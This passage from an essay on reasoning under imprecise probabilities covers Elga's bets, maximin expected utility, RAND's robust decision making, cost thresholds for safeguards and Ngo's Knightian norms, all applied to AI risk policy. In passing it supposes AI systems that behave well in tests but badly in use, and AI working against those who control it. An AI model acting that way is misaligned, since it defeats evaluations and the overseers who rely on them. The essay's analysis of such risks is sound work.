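Elga's objection to ranges is that they permit foolish choices. Let H be a statement such as "it will rain tomorrow". Somebody offers two bets, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | gain $5 | gain $5 |

A person with an exact probability will always accept at least one bet, because Bet A has a positive expected value if H is less than 60% likely and Bet B has one if H is more than 40% likely. If someone's range is 10% to 80%, their committee disagrees about both bets. Bet A, for example, gains $12.50 on average at 10% and loses $5 on average at 80%. If the person may refuse any bet the committee disagrees about, they may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

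Elga considers several ways to forbid this and rejects them all. A person could bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%, but then they would behave as if they had the exact probability that the evidence supposedly fails to support. Refusing Bet A could narrow their range to 60% to 80%, which would make them accept Bet B. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would have to make someone more confident that it will rain. They could also resolve to accept B if they refuse A. But B has the same payoffs and chances whether or not anyone offered A first, so Elga sees no reason why a person who cares only about money should treat it differently.

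Cautious people can escape the objection if they look ahead and choose whatever has the best result under the least favourable probability in their range. If they accept A, they will then want B too, because the two together guarantee $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, they accept A and then B. Chandler replied to Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others made this point about looking ahead. Elga conceded it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

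In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's bets still show that such people should consider their choices together. A government would make the mistake Elga describes if it rejected a safeguard because AI may be harmless, and also rejected a plan for using AI because it may be dangerous, when adopting both would leave the country better off either way.

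### Choosing under a range

The cautious rule that avoids Elga's objection is maximin expected utility. A person using it calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose an AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 units, and halting AI development would prevent it at a loss of 1,000 units. If the range is 1% to 50%, the expected loss without a halt is between 100 and 5,000 units. Someone following the rule would choose the halt, because 1,000 is less than 5,000. If the top of the range were 9%, the worst expected loss without a halt would be 900 units, and they would continue development. The low end of the range has no influence, so whoever decides which estimates are too extreme to include also decides whether to halt.

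*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes the temptation for regulators to eliminate the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, and mentions AI as a possible example. Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maximin expected utility doesn't even protect people from bad outcomes. He imagines two boxes, each with drawers A and B. A person must choose a drawer without knowing which box they face.

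| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average gain $3) | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average gain $5) | $10 for certain |

A person following the rule picks drawer A, because its lowest average gain is $3 and drawer B's is $2. This supposedly cautious person then loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred. The rule guards against the unknown choice of box but treats the known odds inside each box as an ordinary gamble.

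Soares thinks caution belongs in how much people value outcomes. He would refuse to stake $1 million on heads for a chance to get back $2,000,001, and would refuse the same bet on tails, because losing a million dollars would hurt him far more than winning a million would help. But he would gladly take both bets together, since they guarantee a $1 profit. Someone might therefore turn down two bets separately and accept them together without giving up exact probabilities.

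Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, puts less weight on choosing a rule. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its purpose as producing better decisions, not better predictions. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* lays it out, the analysis goes through four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
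2. A computer works out how each policy performs under a great many combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. The decision-makers weigh up whether protection against those conditions is worth its cost, change the policy if it is, and go back to the start.

They repeat the cycle until they settle on a policy. Lempert reports that the second step may involve thousands or millions of runs, and gives the example of a transport plan for the Sacramento region meant to improve mobility while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

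A regulator could try the same thing with a rule that companies must test AI systems before releasing them. Suppose the rule fails in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, and in 1,800 of those failures AI progress is fast and systems behave well in tests but badly in use. The regulator would then know which conditions to worry about and could add monitoring after release. The analysts chose the runs to cover many possibilities, not to match how likely each one is, so these results do not mean that the rule has a 20% chance of failing.

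To decide whether the monitoring is worth its cost, the regulator still needs a rough idea of how likely those conditions are. The method postpones that question but also narrows it, which is an advantage because researchers can study whether systems will behave well in tests but badly in use. The method also needs models good enough to show how policies fail. Transport planners have such models, but a model of the loss of control over AI can include only the mechanisms its builders thought of, and every run may share the same mistake.

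### When the exact number doesn't matter

A commenter on Marcus's blog, who was doing doctoral research on AI risk, recommends starting with the decision and working out which probabilities would change it. If a measure costs C, and removes a share s of the risk of a loss L, it is worth taking when

p > C/(sL).

A safeguard that costs 1 unit and completely prevents a loss of 10,000 is worth buying whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.01%. Two officials who put that probability at 1% and 50% would expect the safeguard to save 100 and 5,000 units, so both should buy it, and they don't need to agree on a probability first.

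| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguard | 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Cheap safeguard that rarely helps | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Halt to AI development | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Halt that half works | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |

The official at 1% should vote against a halt, and the one at 50% should vote for it. The 10% threshold also lies between the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave and the 12.3% that the AI models gave. People who refuse to give any number can therefore still agree on cheap, effective measures, but they cannot settle the argument over expensive ones, which cause most of the political conflict.

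The threshold depends as much on how well the measure works as on the total risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a measure's effectiveness is especially hard to estimate for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as they improve their products. It is therefore unclear what would happen without any safety measures, and forecasters who estimate the probability of doom usually don't say how much preventive effort they are assuming.

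Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is too strict. It rules out any safeguard whose only benefit is protection against the risk, just as it would rule out fire insurance, which loses the buyer money if there is no fire. The safeguard in the table costs 1 unit and achieves nothing if the risk is zero, but it is well worth its cost if the risk is 0.1%.

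The threshold can become absurdly low when the possible loss is enormous, as with the asteroid in Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman, and nobody can tell whether a strange new risk is above or below it. *Not Even Wrong* calls this problem by its common name, Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens unimaginable harm if refused. However small the chance that he can carry out the threat, he can always threaten more harm to offset the low probability.

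Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI forecasts work in a similar way. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. A 1% probability is not tiny, and homeowners routinely insure against less likely fires. The problem is that the 1% estimate may rest on little evidence. One sensible response is to start with cheap, easily reversed measures, as Cosmos Institute recommends, and to demand better evidence before taking costly or permanent ones. This works only if that evidence is likely to arrive in time to act on it.

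### Talking to people who expect more doubt

A number can also cause confusion because people disagree about what it already includes. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first allow for gaps in the model that they can't identify. He calls this an allowance for Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and thinks people should make it when they talk about the distant future. Someone in 1823 guessing the fastest-moving science of 2023, for example, could not have named computer science, because the idea did not exist.

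Trouble starts when people with these two habits debate each other. The first person gives AI a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and explains that they see hardly any plausible way for humanity to survive. The second thinks nobody can predict that far ahead, takes the 90% as a claim to have done so, and stops listening to the reasons. Ngo reports that this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

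In the notation for argument failure, the first person reports something close to P(X|A), but the second takes it to be P(X), which can be much lower if the fallback probability is low. Someone could sincerely give either number when asked how likely X is.

Ngo recommends describing one's model instead of the world. "I see very few plausible paths to survival" prompts questions about the paths, whereas "we're all going to die" prompts an argument about arrogance. People who do give a number should say whether it allows for what they may have missed. This loses a little rhetorical force.

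Ngo would also let people put some probability on neither answer, because the question may turn out to be confused. If humans have merged with machines a thousand years from now, it may be unclear whether humanity is extinct. Suppose someone gives 40% to catastrophe, 30% to no catastrophe and 30% to "I may be thinking about this in the wrong way". Ngo admits that people often add the last share to whichever side they think has no burden of proof. Two people with these same beliefs could then report risks of 40% and 70%, a confusion they would avoid by stating all three figures.

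A commenter suggested that speakers instead name the circumstances in which their model would fail, for example if AI turned out to be bad at improving itself. This gives the listener something specific to dispute. Ngo replied that he had in mind more basic doubts, such as whether self-improvement is even a useful way to think about future AI. Another commenter doubted that better wording would help much with someone like Cowen, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to reason about new technologies.

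Soares objects to treating Knightian uncertainty as a special kind of uncertainty. He thinks the label covers two ordinary human limitations, failing to think of every possibility and being unable to turn a vague feeling into an exact number. In both cases, he advises adjusting the estimate if there is reason to think it is wrong in a particular direction, and otherwise keeping it and expecting it to change.

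He applies this to the chance that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. Unforeseen events will probably affect the answer, but one can still ask whether they tend to make cures easier or harder to find. If they tend to make cures easier to find, the estimate should rise. If there is no way to tell, it should stay at, say, 50%, although the forecaster may expect to hold a very different view in 35 years.

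Soares also sees no reason to assume, as maximin expected utility in effect does, that the unknown will turn out badly. Someone who plays defensively against a fair coin loses money. But Soares would be as defensive as anyone against a real opponent, such as a bookmaker who knows more than his customers. Whether AI counts as such an opponent depends on whether future systems will work against the people who try to control them, which is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.
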